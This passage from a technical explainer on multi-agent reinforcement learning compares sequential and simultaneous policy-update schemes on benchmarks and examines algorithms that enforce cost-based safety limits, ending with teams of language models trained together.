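ACPO also assumes that agents know one another's policies, which Matsunaga and colleagues call a standard assumption in game theory. If all the agents see the same state, each can run copies of the earlier agents' policies to compute their action probabilities without communicating. In a team of 12, this takes 66 extra policy evaluations per time step. If agents see different parts of the state, they have to estimate these probabilities with an additional network, and the optimality proof no longer applies. The copies must also stay current, because if agent 1's policy changes after training and agent 2 keeps the old copy, agent 2 will respond to outdated action probabilities.

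## What do benchmark comparisons of the two schemes show?

No proof covers HATRPO, HAPPO, A2PO or ACPO as people actually run them, so the practical case for each depends on benchmark scores. A2PO scores well, but the results don't show that sequential updating is better in general. HAPPO scores lower than simultaneous algorithms in several comparisons, and very few experiments change only the update schedule.

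### Robots and StarCraft in 2021

*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* first compared HATRPO and HAPPO with MAPPO on three StarCraft battles. All three algorithms reached a 100% win rate, so the battles were too easy to show which was best.

The evidence for sequential updating came from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark in which separate agents control different joints of one simulated robot. HATRPO and HAPPO achieved higher returns than MAPPO and IPPO on every robot, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents.

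In those tests, however, MAPPO and IPPO used one shared network for all the joints, while HATRPO and HAPPO gave each agent its own. Sharing can be very costly when agents need to behave differently. Suppose a team earns 1 only if the first half of its agents choose one action and the second half choose the other. Agents with separate networks can earn 1 every time. If a shared network can't tell the agents apart, the best it can do is choose at random for each of them, and a team of *n* then earns 2/2ⁿ on average. That is 1/2 for two agents, 1/32 for six and 1/512 for ten. Sharing alone could therefore produce a gap that grows with team size. (Many programs avoid this limit by giving the network each agent's number as an input.)

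Two further experiments suggest that sharing a network explains only part of the gap. HATRPO did worse with a shared network, especially on a robot with six agents, but it still beat MAPPO. HATRPO also clearly beat MAPPO and IPPO when those two methods had separate networks.

Comparing HATRPO with MAPPO still doesn't isolate the schedule, because HATRPO limits the KL divergence while MAPPO clips probability ratios. HATRPO's KL limit was also 0.0001 on nine of the 12 robot tasks and different on the other three, whereas MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO used the same clipping range and the same policy learning rate, 0.000005, on all 12. Wang and colleagues later used a rate 60 times as large, 0.0003, for most of these robots. The clipping algorithms may therefore have learned unusually slowly in 2021. HATRPO would have avoided this problem because it calculates its step size from the KL limit. The low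 learning rate could also help explain why HATRPO beat HAPPO on almost every robot, which the 2021 paper attributes to HATRPO's closer match with the theory.

### StarCraft and football in 2023

Wang and colleagues rebuilt all the algorithms on MAPPO's code and tuned them by the same procedure. They tested A2PO on harder StarCraft maps and on full matches against a built-in opponent in a football simulator. The table gives the median win rate averaged over nine StarCraft maps, and then results from five-a-side football.

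| | MAPPO | CoPPO | HAPPO | A2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Simultaneous | Simultaneous | Sequential | Sequential |
| StarCraft win rate, nine maps | 88.7% | 90.5% | 81.9% | 96.9% |
| StarCraft win rate, without HAPPO's two worst maps | 89.3% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 97.1% |
| Football: goals | 1.95 | 4.42 | 2.68 | 9.01 |
| Football: assists | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| Football: successful passes | 19.3% | 35.0% | 48.9% | 67.1% |

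A2PO came first or tied for first on all nine maps. HAPPO, which also updates sequentially, came last of the four on average. The two sequential algorithms are 15 points apart, while the two simultaneous ones differ by less than 2, so we can predict little about an algorithm's performance from its update schedule.

HAPPO's low average comes from two maps, where it won 37.5% and 51.6% of its games against MAPPO's 82.8% and 90.6%. On the other seven, it did slightly better than both simultaneous algorithms. All the algorithms used shared networks on StarCraft, which HAPPO's theory rules out. In later runs by its developers, HAPPO with separate networks won about 66% and 89% of its games on the same two maps, compared with 70% and 94% for MAPPO with a shared network. Most of the original gap therefore seems to come from how HAPPO was set up.

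In five-a-side football, every player had its own network, so network sharing can't explain the differences between algorithms. A2PO won nearly all its matches and scored more than twice as many goals as any other algorithm. But CoPPO, which updates simultaneously, outscored HAPPO, which updates sequentially. After watching recorded games, Wang and colleagues attributed the poor dribbling and shooting of players trained with MAPPO and CoPPO to non-stationarity. That explanation is hard to reconcile with CoPPO outscoring HAPPO, and no experiment tested it directly.

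A2PO's lead over the other algorithms tended to grow on harder tasks. On 14 robot tasks with separate networks, its lead was generally larger for more complex robots. In a navigation task where agents spread out to reach landmarks without colliding, its lead was larger with five agents than with three. It also did well in a version that gave each agent an extra reward based on its own collisions, even though the improvement guarantee assumes a fully shared reward.

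### The 2026 results

ACPO updates its agents simultaneously, but each agent accounts for the action probabilities of the agents before it. Matsunaga and colleagues tested it in a simulated warehouse, where robots must fetch and return shelves without blocking one another. Over ten training runs per task, ACPO beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO on all eight tasks. Its lead was larger in teams of 8 and 12, and largest when those teams worked in the smaller of two warehouses.

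A lead that grows with team size is therefore not unique to sequential updating. Matsunaga and colleagues also tested whether ACPO's gain came only from extra information. When they kept the extra inputs but removed the chain of critics, performance fell to about MAPPO's level. The gain came from how ACPO assigns credit for the team's reward, and it didn't require agents to update in turn.

Matsunaga and colleagues also used SMACv2, a newer set of StarCraft battles with more randomness and more varied units. They included QMIX, an older algorithm that learns action values instead of learning policies directly, as another comparison. The scores are average returns over five runs.

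| Battle | HAPPO | MAPPO | ACPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 15.93 | 17.03 | 16.98 | 16.53 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 11.81 | 11.84 | 12.82 | 14.33 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 13.39 | 14.57 | 15.23 | 14.53 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 10.57 | 12.03 | 13.98 | 13.50 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 10.77 | 12.48 | 13.52 | 14.61 |

MAPPO scored higher than HAPPO in all five battles. The difference could easily be due to chance in the battles with five agents, but with ten agents it was two to three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between such averages). The comparison is a useful independent check because Matsunaga and colleagues were promoting a third algorithm and had no obvious reason to favour MAPPO over HAPPO.

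ACPO's own advantage is less certain here. It beat MAPPO in four of the five battles, but never by more than about 1.5 standard errors, and QMIX had the highest average over all five. On five robot tasks, ACPO matched or beat MAPPO, HAPPO and HATRPO. Those scores come from a newer version of the simulator, so they can't be compared directly with older scores.

Clip-HAPPO, which also updates sequentially, did better than HAPPO in most of Le and Ta's tests. This is further evidence that HAPPO's scores are a poor measure of what sequential updating can achieve.

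### Can an experiment change only the schedule?

If agents have separate networks and learn from one rollout, optimising MAPPO's objective one after another would give the same policies as doing so simultaneously, because each agent's objective depends only on the old data and its own policy. Updating in sequence matters only when later agents use what earlier agents have changed, as they do in HAPPO through the factor *M*. The closest test of the schedule is therefore a comparison of HAPPO with MAPPO, using separate networks and the same settings for both. Even this comparison measures the benefit of the information in *M* together with the noise that *M* adds.

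Results from such comparisons are mixed but lean towards HAPPO. In five-a-side football, HAPPO scored 2.68 goals to MAPPO's 1.95, but the reported spread was about one goal for each algorithm. HAPPO's developers found a clearer difference with a pair of simulated robot hands, where HAPPO did better on all three tasks, with three training runs each. Both algorithms used separate networks in these tests.

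In Nekoei and colleagues' Q-learning experiments, purely sequential learning did better than simultaneous learning on only some tasks. These experiments don't isolate the effect of the update schedule, because the sequential version also used less of the data. An agent waiting for its turn learned nothing from the experience the team was collecting.

A2PO's results are harder to interpret because it has additional features, such as joint clipping and a correction for old data. The best evidence that the schedule matters is that this kind of correction helped HAPPO but not, in general, MAPPO or CoPPO. Wang and colleagues attribute A2PO's remaining lead over the corrected HAPPO to joint clipping. CoPPO, which updates agents simultaneously, also clips the joint ratio, and both it and A2PO were more stable than the other algorithms on StarCraft, so simultaneous learners can get that benefit too.

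The two schemes can also differ in the number of optimisation steps. If ten agents share one network and update in turn, the network may receive ten times as many updates per round as under a simultaneous schedule. Wang and colleagues compensated by dividing the number of passes over the data by the number of agents, rounding up. Separate networks mostly avoid the problem, because each can make the same number of passes under either schedule.

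Tuning is a smaller concern in the later studies than in 2021. Wang and colleagues searched over learning rates and one other setting for every algorithm. But they also searched over the number of batches into which they divided large teams, which matters only for sequential updates. Matsunaga and colleagues used their MAPPO settings for ACPO without further tuning, which makes ACPO's lead over MAPPO in the warehouse more convincing.

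### The cost of waiting

If an algorithm reuses one rollout for every agent, simultaneous and sequential updates need the same amount of new experience per round. The two schedules differ in how long they take to compute new policies from it. Wang and colleagues timed data collection and policy updates separately.

| Task | Total time, MAPPO | Total time, HAPPO | Total time, A2PO | Updating only, MAPPO | Updating only, A2PO |
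|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, 2 agents | 2 h 0 min | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 31 min | 15 min | 31 min |
| Humanoid robot, 17 agents | 12 h 9 min | 16 h 55 min | 19 h 25 min | 2 h 3 min | 7 h 26 min |
| StarCraft, 27 agents | 13 h 23 min | 16 h 2 min | 15 h 53 min | 4 h 52 min | 7 h 46 min |
| Five-a-side football | 34 h 46 min | 39 h 26 min | 37 h 26 min | 1 h 59 min | 7 h 24 min |

Wang and colleagues found that A2PO kept its advantage when they plotted performance against hours instead of time steps, on the two-agent humanoid and in 11-a-side football. In football, A2PO spent almost four times as long on updates as MAPPO, but the whole run took only 8% longer because simulating the matches took most of the time. For the larger teams, A2PO also updated agents in batches, which kept update time well below what one update per agent would have required.

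The timings are rough. On the 17-agent humanoid, for instance, CoPPO spent five hours longer than MAPPO collecting data, although both collect it the same way and spent almost the same time on updates. Differences of an hour or two in total time may therefore have little to do with the algorithms.

How much longer sequential updates take also depends on the simulator's speed. If data collection for the 17-agent humanoid were ten times faster and updates took as long as they do now, A2PO would need about 2.8 times as long as MAPPO, up from 1.6. Parallel hardware widens the gap further when agents have separate networks. With one processor per agent, a simultaneous round takes only as long as the slowest agent's update, whereas in a sequential round most of the processors are idle at any given time. On limited hardware, sequential updates have the advantage of needing less memory, because each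 handles less data at once. Wang and colleagues point out that this allows larger portions of data per step, which saves some time.

Matsunaga and colleagues measured how running time grows with team size in the warehouse, using five million time steps per run. With 2 to 12 agents, ACPO took about as long as MAPPO, while HAPPO and HATRPO were substantially slower. They left HATRPO out of the SMACv2 comparison because they estimated that training it could take up to 40 days.

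## How do policy updates break safety limits, and does sequential updating prevent it?

Suppose a team has a limit of 10 on its expected cost, where cost measures some kind of harm, and its current joint policy costs 8. Two agents each find a change that raises the return and adds 1.5 to the cost. If they update simultaneously, each change fits within the remaining 2, but together they raise the cost to 11. If they take turns, the first change raises the cost to 9.5, which leaves the second agent room for only 0.5, so it must make a smaller change or keep its old policy.

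A team that loses some return in one round can recover it in the next, but it can't undo a collision. A safety limit therefore has to hold for every joint policy the team runs while learning.

Instead of having the agents take turns, the designer could give each agent half of the room in advance, and the cost in this example could then never exceed 10. But this works only because the total increase in cost is the sum of the two agents' separate increases. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, mention two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other. Suppose a collision costs 100 and happens only if both cars cross. Each car currently crosses with a probability of 0.2, so the expected cost is 4, which leaves room of 6 below the limit of 10.

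| Update | Car 1 crosses | Car 2 crosses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Both raise their probability to 0.4 simultaneously | 0.40 | 0.40 | 16 |
| Each uses half of the room simultaneously | 0.35 | 0.35 | 12.25 |
| Car 1, then car 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 10 |

If each car gets half of the room, either car's change alone would add 3 to the cost. The other 2.25 is a cross term like the one in the two-number game, but here it appears in the cost. A fixed split keeps the cost within the limit only if it also leaves some room for cross terms. In this case, both cars could go up to about 0.316.

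### Limits in a Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with cost functions and a limit for each of them. In the version that Gu and colleagues use, all agents share one reward, but each agent *i* has its own costs. With one cost per agent, the requirement is

$$J_c^i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, C^i(s_t, a_t^i)\right] \le c^i$$

where $C^i$ is the cost at a single time step and $c^i$ is the limit. A joint policy that respects every limit is feasible.

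An agent's cost at each step depends on the state and the agent's own action. Other agents can still affect the agent's later costs by changing which states come next. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at that moment, but the traffic it causes can soon put other cars at risk.

Other researchers use a single cost that depends on the joint action, as in the opening example. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue that safety concerns the whole team, since a collision between two agents can make the team fail. They also note that an agent can estimate its own cost from local information, but estimating a team cost requires every agent's observations and actions, which becomes harder as the team grows.

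### A guarantee for return and cost together

Gu and colleagues' algorithm, multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), adds cost limits to HATRL's sequential updates. Its idealised form rests on an upper bound for each agent's cost:

$$J_c^i(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\le\; J_c^i(\pi_{\text{old}}) + L_c^i + \nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n} D^h, \qquad \nu^i = \frac{4\gamma A_{c,\max}^i}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The cost surrogate $L_c^i$ estimates how agent *i*'s policy change affects its own cost. $A_{c,\max}^i$ is the size of the largest cost advantage. The sum includes every agent's KL divergence because any agent's policy change can shift the states that agent *i* visits.

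The agents update in a random order. Each one maximises the same term as in HATRL, its surrogate gain in return minus a KL penalty, but may choose only from a restricted set of policies. The new policy must keep the bound on the agent's own cost within its limit, counting the KL divergence that earlier agents have already used. It must also protect everyone else's limit by staying within an allowed radius. For the *m*-th agent to update, this radius is

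$$\delta^m = \min_{l \neq m}\left(\frac{c^l - J_c^l(\pi_{\text{old}}) - L_c^l}{\nu^l} - \sum_{h<m} D^h\right)$$

where $L_c^l$ is zero for agents that have not yet updated. The fraction is the total KL divergence that agent *l*'s remaining room can absorb, and the sum is what earlier agents have spent.

Gu and colleagues state a theorem that this procedure guarantees both monotonic improvement and feasibility at every round. The argument for improvement carries over from HATRL because an agent's old policy is always in the restricted set.

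The radius makes the agents compete for room. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν is 39,600, so an agent with room for 2 can absorb a total KL divergence of about 0.00005. The penalty on the return already keeps each agent's KL divergence below about 0.000013, and a step of that size uses about 0.5 of that 2. The first four agents to update can therefore use all the room, even if their changes don't affect the cost in question.

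If a later agent is exactly at its limit, the first agent's radius is zero, so the first agent must keep its old policy even if a change would lower the other agent's cost. The agent at its limit can move below it by reducing its own cost, but it maximises return and may have no reason to do so. Two agents at their limits block each other permanently, because each one makes the other's radius zero in every order. This is awkward because the best feasible policy is often exactly at a limit.

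The starting policy must also be feasible. If one agent is already over its limit, the radius for the others becomes negative, so no policy, not even the current one, satisfies the condition.

### A gap in the cost bound

The safety half of the theorem fails because the cost bound has a gap. To see why, suppose agent 1 runs a red light with probability 0.1, and that when it does, agent 2 incurs a cost of 10 at the next step whatever agent 2 does. Ignoring discounting, agent 2's expected cost is 1. If agent 1 raises its probability to 0.2, agent 2's expected cost doubles to 2.

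According to the bound, agent 2's cost can't rise. Its policy hasn't changed, so its surrogate is zero. Its actions don't affect its cost, so its largest cost advantage is zero, and so is $\nu^2$. The formula for the radius divides agent 2's room by this constant, so it places no limit on agent 1. If agent 2's actions had a tiny effect on its cost, the constant would be positive but still far too small.

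The proof uses the wrong cost advantage. It applies the single-agent trust-region bound to the whole team, which requires the advantage of the joint action. It then substitutes an advantage that depends only on agent *i*'s action and averages over the other agents' actions under their old policies. This omits the direct effect of the other agents' policy changes, which grows in proportion to the size of those changes, and leaves only a penalty that grows with the square of that size.

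Aydeniz and colleagues extend the bound to team costs, where the gap is easier to see. Their bound includes only one agent's surrogate. If the opening example lasts a single step, the penalty is zero and the bound is 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, but the true cost is 11.

The HATRL bound offers a repair. It applies to any discounted sum, so it works for a cost as well as for a return if the penalty is added instead of subtracted. Let $L_k^l$ be agent *l*'s average advantage for cost *k*, given the new policies of the agents before it, and let $C_k$ be HATRL's constant with the largest joint advantage for that cost. The *m*-th agent then chooses a policy for which, for every cost in the team,

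$$J_k(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_{l=1}^{m}\left(L_k^l + C_k D^l\right) \;\le\; c_k$$

The left-hand side is an upper bound on the cost after the *m*-th update. An agent that keeps its old policy adds zero to this bound, so if the team started feasible, each agent has at least one permissible choice. The return can't fall, for the same reason as before. The condition covers both individual and team costs, and in the opening example it leaves the second agent exactly 0.5.

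It also loosens the deadlock, because an agent may now update its policy while another is at its limit, provided that the update lowers the other's cost by at least the penalty. But every agent has to evaluate all of the team's costs, which requires exact joint advantages.

Simultaneous learners can have a similar guarantee. If each of *N* agents uses the larger KL penalty that covers pairwise cross terms and keeps its own contribution to a cost below 1/*N* of the room left under the limit, the total stays within the limit, even though no agent sees the others' updates. An agent that doesn't need its share can't pass it to another, so sequential updating makes better use of the room.

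### What the working algorithms keep

The practical version of MACPO omits both the radius and the KL penalties. Each agent maximises its surrogate return while keeping its average KL divergence below a fixed value and the old cost plus its own cost surrogate below its limit. As in HATRPO, the factor *M* accounts for earlier agents' changes when later agents update, but it enters only the return. Each agent calculates its cost surrogate as though the other agents still had their old policies, as in a simultaneous update.

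The algorithm also approximates the cost as linear near the old policy, so a step that satisfies the limits under this approximation may still violate them. A line search shortens the step until the sampled data satisfy the limits. If that fails, the agent takes a recovery step, which is HATRPO's update with the cost gradient replacing the return gradient and the sign reversed. This step reduces the cost as fast as possible and ignores the return, so the team gives up monotonic improvement in that round. However, the practical algorithm can start from an unsafe policy, while the theorem requires a safe one.

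This recovery step handles one limit per agent. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) extends it to several limits by weighting each cost according to how far it exceeds its limit. If an agent exceeds one limit by 1 and another by 2, the costs get weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. Costs within their limits get a weight of zero, so a recovery step may push one of those costs over its limit.

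They mainly aim to train a small team and then use the same policies in a larger one without further training. Each agent's network can combine messages from any number of neighbours. The theory again relies on sequential updates, but the practical objective pairs every agent with its partners' old policies. A guarantee about updates also wouldn't cover what happens after the transfer, when more agents share the same space and their policies no longer change.

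Gu and colleagues also propose MAPPO-Lagrangian, which replaces the hard limit on cost with a penalty. Each agent maximises the return minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while it is below. The agent can then use a clipped objective, as in HAPPO.

Penalty weights of this kind tend to overshoot. Suppose an agent's return and cost both equal *x*, the cost limit is 10, and the penalty weight is λ. The agent raises *x* while λ is below 1 and lowers it while λ is above 1. Around the resting point, where *x* is 10 and λ is 1, the updates follow the same pattern as in the game *xy*, where alternating updates circle the equilibrium without reaching it. With a step size of 0.5 for both, a starting cost of 8 and a starting λ of 0, the cost reaches 10 in round 4. Because λ is still 0 then,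 the cost keeps rising to about 11.0 in round 7 and doesn't fall below 10 until round 11.

In *TRIDENT*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) object to Lagrangian methods because an agent may act unsafely while the multiplier is still oscillating. MAPPO-Lagrangian has a slightly different weakness. It resets its multipliers to zero for each agent in each round, and in the published experiments it took five steps after each reset. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that, early in training, five steps can be too few for the multipliers to rise far enough.

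### Potential games with a shared limit

Penalizing cost has a deeper problem in teams. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two agents that share a reward and play once. The team incurs a cost of 1 if both agents choose action 2 and no cost otherwise, and its expected cost must not exceed 0.5.

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
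|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 4, at a cost of 1 |

The best feasible policy for independent agents is for each to choose action 2 with a probability of about 0.71, which earns about 3.09. No Lagrange multiplier on the cost leads them to this policy. The multiplier that solves the dual problem is 1, which lowers the payoff when both play 2 from 4 to 3, the same as when both play 1. An algorithm that settles on both playing 2 has a cost of 1, twice the limit.

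A single agent controlling both actions could avoid this difficulty by tossing a coin to choose between (1, 1) and (2, 2), which gives an expected reward of 3.5 and an expected cost of exactly 0.5. Agents that choose independently can't share a coin toss, so the mathematics that justifies Lagrange multipliers for one learner doesn't hold for several.

Alatur and colleagues therefore have the agents update one at a time while staying within the safety limit. Their method applies to constrained Markov potential games, which add shared costs to the potential games discussed earlier. The agents start from a feasible joint policy. In each iteration, every agent computes its best feasible policy with the others' policies held fixed, and only the agent with the largest gain changes its policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Every joint policy along the way is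 feasible because only one agent changes at a time, and it has checked its new policy against the others' current policies.

The table shows both the benefit and the drawback of this rule. Suppose both agents start by choosing each action half the time, for a return of 2.75 and a cost of 0.25. If one agent keeps this policy, the other does best by always playing action 2, which raises the cost to the limit of 0.5. If both switch simultaneously, the cost rises to 1 and breaks the limit. If only one switches, the return rises to 3 and the limit holds, but the other agent can no longer play action 2 more often, so the team's return stays at 3 instead of 3.09. This is still a constrained Nash equilibrium, since neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy within the limit.

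When the agents don't know the game in advance, safety makes learning slower. Alatur and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to come within ε of an equilibrium grows like 1/ε³ if the agents can query a simulator about any state and action. If the agents have to learn by acting and stay safe while they explore, the bound grows like 1/ε⁵ and needs further assumptions. Halving ε multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32.

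In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) have the agents update simultaneously instead of taking turns. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and rewards, and a shared cost. In every round, the agents improve the potential minus a penalty on the squared distance from their old joint policy. They add a similar penalty to the cost, so the limit becomes stricter the further they move. This leaves room for the other agents' changes, as the two cars had to do at the junction. The agents solve each round's problem by alternating between improving the objective and reducing the cost.

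Jordan and colleagues prove that, under technical conditions on the constraint, this converges to an approximate constrained equilibrium. Agents therefore do not need to take turns to reach one. However, the guarantee covers only the end result of learning, whereas Alatur and colleagues' method keeps every joint policy feasible along the way. Jordan and colleagues' proof also requires all agents to share a single cost function, and they leave the case of different costs, which MACPO was built for, to future work.

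### Violations in experiments

Gu and colleagues tested their algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, on simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents. In two of the robot families, an agent incurs a cost of 1 at every step when the robot is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. Over five training runs per task, both algorithms started from unsafe policies and reduced costs to zero or nearly zero, MACPO more steadily. MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO heavily violated the safety limits. HAPPO also earned the highest return on every task, so MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian gave up some return for safety.

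These comparisons show that including the costs in training helps. They don't isolate the effect of update order, because the three baselines had no constraints. HAPPO's violations do show that sequential updating doesn't provide safety by itself, since HAPPO updates its agents in turn without using the cost.

Meng and colleagues come closer to a direct test. Their algorithm, TRIDENT, controls drones that relay and process data for people on the ground, with limits on energy use and coverage. The agents update in sequence, each taking the earlier agents' new policies as given. If the current policy exceeds a limit, the agent takes a recovery step. (Meng and colleagues say MACPO would instead keep its previous policy, but MACPO also has a recovery step.) The table gives the sum of the violation percentages for the two limits over ten training runs.

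| Algorithm | Cost limits in training | Sequential updates | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | No | No | 28.7 |
| HAPPO | No | Yes | 24.1 |
| MACPO | Yes | Yes | 5.9 |
| TRIDENT without sequential updates | Yes | No | 3.7 |
| TRIDENT | Yes | Yes | 1.4 |

Removing only the sequential updates raised TRIDENT's violations from 1.4 to 3.7 and slightly lowered its return. This supports the argument from the opening example, but the result comes from one task with four drones. Meng and colleagues also give no error bars for it and don't describe how the agents updated instead. The constraint mechanism mattered more than the update order. Replacing it with a Lagrangian one while keeping the sequential updates raised violations to 8.3, and removing the trust region raised them to 7.5.

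TRIDENT's theoretical guarantee also allows individual rounds to exceed the safety limit. It bounds only the total violation over *K* rounds, by a multiple of √*K*. If violations totaled 10 over 100 rounds, growth at this rate would bring the total to 100 over 10,000 rounds, even though the average per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. In the proof, each round can overshoot the limit by an amount that depends on the trust region, and recovery steps then shrink the excess by a constant factor. The proof requires a smaller trust region for longer training runs, but the experiments used a fixed size of 0.01. Even so, Meng and colleagues report that measured violations closely followed a √*K* curve in two of their tasks.

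Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) studied safety limits that apply to the whole team. They point out that a shared cost measures how badly the team has done but not whose actions were responsible. If three robots push a package towards an obstacle and all receive the same penalty, they may all back off and get stuck. Their method, SafeDiSTL, calculates how sensitive the team's safety margin is to each agent's action and divides the penalty accordingly. If the violation grows by 3 and one robot's action has four times as much influence as either of the other two, the robots receive penalties of 6, 1.5 and 1.5, which still average 3.

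They measured the percentage of test episodes in which the team kept its limit throughout. The averages are over six training runs.

| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a package, one obstacle | 10.4% | 9.1% | 33.4% | 82.0% |
| Moving a package, two obstacles | 4.5% | 8.0% | 22.8% | 55.4% |
| Moving a package, three obstacles | 2.6% | 7.5% | 21.2% | 17.4% |
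| Travelling while staying in radio contact | 0.9% | 31.3% | 56.6% | 54.7% |

With one obstacle, MACPO stayed within the safety limit no more often than MAPPO, which does not take the limit into account. MACPO did not deliver the package in any of the three settings, so it may have been badly suited to the task or poorly tuned. It did much better in a traffic simulation, where the central region never exceeded its limit, although MACPO completed only 48% as many trips as MAPPO. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as MAPPO and spent almost no time over the limit.

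MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian updated their agents in turn in these tests. SafeDiSTL used one shared network for the package and travel tasks, so all its agents changed at once, yet it kept the limit far more often than the other two with one or two obstacles. The methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the update schedule. Zheng and colleagues' variations of their method suggest that the difference comes from how the penalty is divided among the robots. With equal penalties for all robots, one version kept the limit in 74% of one-obstacle episodes but delivered the package in only 0.5%, compared with 42% for the full method.

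SafeDiSTL needs either a differentiable simulator or many extra simulations to estimate gradients. It also measures only the size of an agent's influence, so a robot steering the package away from an obstacle can receive a large share of the penalty. Zheng and colleagues mention another algorithm, IsCPO, that passes information along the update order so that later agents account for earlier agents' effect on a shared cost. The opening example needs this correction, which the practical version of MACPO omits.

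### Average cost and single runs

Every limit in MACPO's theorem applies to an expected cost. If 99 runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, so the team meets a limit of 10. If costs are never negative, this limit ensures that at most one run in ten can have a cost of 100 or more, but it can't rule out any particular accident.

Discounting weakens the limit further. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and the team must keep its expected discounted cost below 0.01. If every collision happened immediately, fewer than 1% of runs could end in one. With γ = 0.99, a collision after 200 steps counts for only 0.13, so about 7.5% of runs could end that way within the limit.

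The team also has to estimate its cost from samples. If the cost of a run typically varies by about 10 from the average, it takes roughly 1,600 runs to estimate the average to within 0.5. With fewer runs, a policy can exceed its limit by that much and still appear to meet it. Zheng and colleagues list sampling error, local approximations and incomplete line searches among the reasons practical updates don't guarantee that every run satisfies the constraint.

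Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, distinguish limits on expected cumulative cost from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step. For example, exceeding a robot arm's maximum torque once can damage the hardware beyond repair. Kushwaha and colleagues note that learning algorithms struggle with such constraints, and that designers often enforce them with an external safety filter, which checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces it if necessary.

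A filter works regardless of how or when the policies change. In Meng and colleagues' simulation of a road junction, a filtered method had no collisions during training, compared with 2.1 for MACPO on their measure, but it earned a lower reward (39.8 against 45.6). TRIDENT, which has no filter to rule out collisions, also had none and earned 47.8. But a filter must take all the agents into account. If each car has its own filter that lets it cross whenever the junction is empty, two cars that arrive together will both drive in.

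## What follows for AI agents that are trained or deployed together?

The evidence comes mainly from games defined by payoff tables, simulated robots and video games. Whether it applies to AI agents built on language models depends partly on who controls the updates. A developer who trains a whole team can choose the update schedule, or freeze one agent while another learns, and researchers have tried both. Organisations that deploy their agents separately have no common update schedule, and applying the theory to them is extrapolation.

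### Language models trained as a team

In a typical team of language models, one model plans or gathers evidence, and another uses its output to solve the problem. The models act in turn, but if they update simultaneously, the planner learns from how the solver handled its plans before the solver's own update.

Developers use several update schedules. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) updates all the models from one shared batch of experience. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) describes its two agents as taking alternating steps, but both steps use the same rollouts and can run in parallel, so this is a simultaneous update. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) freezes one agent while the other learns if the two have separate weights. *SAT* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) updates agents one after another from a single rollout and, like A2PO, reweights the data to account for earlier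 updates.

ReMA comes closest to a direct comparison of update schedules. On a set of 133 maths problems, two agents that shared weights and updated simultaneously learned noticeably faster than two agents with separate weights that took turns updating, though all versions eventually solved nearly all the training problems. However, the comparison changes both the schedule and weight sharing. With shared weights, every update trains both roles, whereas with separate weights, one agent is frozen while the other trains. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports higher average scores than independent PPO in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size, but it compares whole methods, not schedules.

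Xie and colleagues claim a guarantee of monotonic improvement for SAT, but their bound has the same weakness as Sun and colleagues' bound for simultaneous learners. If an agent's update has a KL divergence of *D*, its surrogate gain is at most

$$\frac{A_{\max}\sqrt{2D}}{1-\gamma}$$

and the penalty for the shift in visited states is γ/(1 − γ) times this amount. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 99 times the largest possible gain. Whatever the step size, the bound can show an improvement only if γ is below one half. HATRL's bound doesn't have this fault, and it also covers language models with separate weights and a shared reward, under the same idealised conditions as before.

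### Instability with another cause

Training runs with several language models can become unstable for reasons other than changing partners. Dr. MAS traces one such failure to how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no critic, scales rewards. The team of agents attempts each question several times. GRPO calculates an advantage for each attempt by subtracting the average reward across those attempts from the attempt's own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Every agent that took part in an attempt gets the same advantage.

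This can make an agent's updates unusually large when agents take part in different attempts. Suppose a team makes ten attempts, of which nine succeed with a reward of 1 and one fails with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each success has an advantage of 0.33 and the failure has an advantage of −3. If the search agent took part in only one success and the failure, its squared advantages average about 4.6, compared with 1 for the whole group, so its updates are unusually large. Dr. MAS scales each agent's rewards using only the attempts in which that agent acted, which gives the search agent advantages of 1 and −1.

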